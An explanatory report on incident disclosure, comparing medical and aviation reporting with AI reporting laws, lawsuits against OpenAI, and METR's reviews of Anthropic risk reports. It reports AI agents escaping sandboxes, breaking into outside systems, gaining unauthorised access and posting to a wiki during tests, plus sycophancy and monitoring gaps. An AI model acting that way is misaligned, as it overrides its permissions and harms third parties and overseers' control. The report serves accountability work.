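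Researchers have to read patients' records to count injuries. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) reviewed the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals that already worked hard on safety. Across all their methods, they found 393 injuries from medical care, only four of which had been caught by voluntary reports. In *Temporal Trends in Rates of Patient Harm Resulting from Medical Care*, Landrigan, Parry and colleagues (2010) used record reviews to follow ten North Carolina hospitals from 2002 to 2007. Although the state was unusually active in patient safety, they found about 25 harms per 100 admissions and no significant improvement. The study didn't test disclosure programmes, but counting reports or lawsuits could not have produced these findings.

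Protecting apologies doesn't seem to be enough even to reduce claims. Many American states bar patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) found in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* that these laws didn't reduce malpractice risk, and that doctors who didn't perform surgery became more likely to be sued. An apology may alert a patient to an error without giving them an explanation or compensation, both of which Michigan's programme offered.

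### What AI companies must report

AI companies face three sets of reporting rules. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and they can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act.

| Rule | What companies must report | To whom, and how soon | Maximum fine |
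|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | New York's new digital office, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breaches, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, within 5 days for a breach and 15 for harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

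The RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists the fines. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that the state's attorney general announced on 17 November a team to enforce the law.

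Like aviation's reporting programs, these laws keep incident reports confidential. New York exempts the reports from its public records law, and California's go to the state instead of the public. But none of them offers anything like the FAA's penalty waiver for a company that promptly reports an accidental violation.

They also leave out many near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm, which would include the United crew's narrow escape. SB 53 is much narrower. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI didn't have to report the July break-in because it hurt no one, caused no catastrophe, and happened during a type of safety test that the law excludes.

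Sycophancy and overconfidence would rarely qualify either. SB 53 probably would not have required OpenAI to report its sycophantic April 2025 update. The EU's category of serious harm to health might cover a user's mental health crisis, but the company would first have to learn of the crisis and connect it to the chatbot.

Nobody can yet say how well these duties work. California's first annual summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027, and New York's law hasn't taken effect. The EU's AI Office doesn't appear to have published any figures. No study has tested whether requiring or protecting the disclosure of AI incidents reduces their number or the harm they cause.

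### Holding a company to its own rules

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken this rule by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with that rating, and that the Midas Project found no sign of them.

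OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it was confident it had complied with the law. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release, and that an older, weaker model had already topped public tests of independent work.

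California's attorney general wouldn't say whether the state was investigating, so the claim remains an allegation. It does expose a weakness in SB 53, which gives companies a reason to promise less or write more vaguely because it is easier to catch them breaking a precise promise. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points. That doesn't prove SB 53 was the reason, since competition could have had the same effect.

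### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that it ignored or missed warning signs before the July break-in. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

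The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. California makes all of these claims on "information and belief", as Florida did in its suit, and no court has ruled on them.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

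The difference between 80 and 27 doesn't prove that OpenAI hid dangerous incidents, because some incidents may have been trivial or too similar to report separately. But outsiders can't judge this without a description of each one.

The fines the state seeks could be small. At $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, they would start at about $265,000 if a court counted each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged conduct, which could cost it far more.

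The suit's effect on future disclosure depends on what a court punishes. A penalty for misleading the public or withholding incidents would give companies more reason to disclose. If OpenAI were instead penalized mainly for failures it had disclosed voluntarily, other companies would volunteer less. NASA's system avoids some of this conflict because one agency collects reports and another punishes pilots, whereas California's attorney general both asked OpenAI for information and sued it.

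OpenAI has also started to disclose more on its own. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had kept quiet for weeks after learning that agents from its tests had filled a dormant German wiki with posts. In The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a spokesperson says the legal team didn't discourage an investigation. OpenAI argued that there was no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The Next Web notes that OpenAI had signed the EU code, but agrees that the incident didn't clearly fit any of the code's categories.

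On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, but it followed an exposure in the press, so it is better evidence that a high risk of exposure encourages disclosure than that companies disclose of their own accord.

### What an outside reader can check

An independent review can catch problems that a company overlooked or played down, if the reviewer sees enough. METR, which also tests AI models, published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, on different terms.

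In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report for the October review. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

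The reviewers who read the internal report could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete. They saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view.

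Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or removed parts of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Still, if a company can veto a review, readers can't know how many critical reviews were never published.

METR had better terms for a November review of the risks from AI that automates AI research. It saw extensive private data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An earlier review, from May, had some effect on what Anthropic published, since METR (2026) expected the company to revise its public report along the lines they had discussed. Such revisions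 are useful if they make the report more accurate, but they don't by themselves make the models safer.

Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes that followed the disclosures, but it is too early to tell whether they reduced such incidents.

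A company that searches hard for failures will look worse in any simple count of incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post, but Anthropic's models probably don't misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. The list also contains two cases that companies shared anonymously, a small step towards NASA's approach.

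### Whistleblowers and outside researchers

Employees often know about a failure long before regulators do. SB 53 forbids companies from retaliating against staff who report catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report them internally. The protection mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage such risks. A product manager worried about sycophancy would have to rely on other laws or on the company's own rules. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites staff to report AI safety concerns as well as retaliation, even when they aren't sure that anything counts as misconduct. As recently as May 2024, however, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after they became public.

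Money may encourage employees to report fraud more than protection does. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can receive a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Health care fraud may also be easier for employees to spot, so the reward might not explain the whole difference.

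Software companies also pay outsiders to find security flaws. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) found that Google and Mozilla had each spent less than $600,000 on rewards over three years. The rewarded reports accounted for about a quarter of the flaws the companies fixed and announced in their browsers, Chrome and Firefox. Fixing a flaw before attackers find it is closer to preventing harm than collecting another report is, although the researchers didn't measure how many attacks the fixes prevented.

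AI companies run similar programmes, but usually for security flaws or ways around a model's safeguards. When OpenAI launched its programme in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of its models' responses, so a user who proved that ChatGPT was sycophantic would have earned nothing. Rewarding reports of sycophancy would be harder than rewarding reports of browser flaws, because a company can test whether a browser exploit works, but one flattering reply is little evidence of sycophancy. The company could pay for a set of prompts on which the model reliably abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees.

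### Paying executives for safety

A company can also hold its leaders financially responsible for failures. After a government panel criticised Microsoft's security in 2024, the company tied a third of the individual performance part of its top executives' bonuses to cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked for a smaller cash bonus and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. No published study separates the effect of these changes from that of the security programme Microsoft started at about the same time.

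Safety bonuses can go wrong, as they did at Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. Eleven workers died when the rig exploded in 2010, but the company called that year its best ever for safety and paid executives accordingly. Its bonus formula used the rate of recordable incidents and their potential severity, and both measures looked good for the year as a whole. After public criticism, executives donated the safety part of their bonuses to the victims' families.

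An AI company that paid its leaders for having few reported incidents would give them a reason to discourage staff from reporting. It could instead pay them for how quickly teams fix reported problems, and have an outside reviewer search a random sample of logs for unreported incidents.
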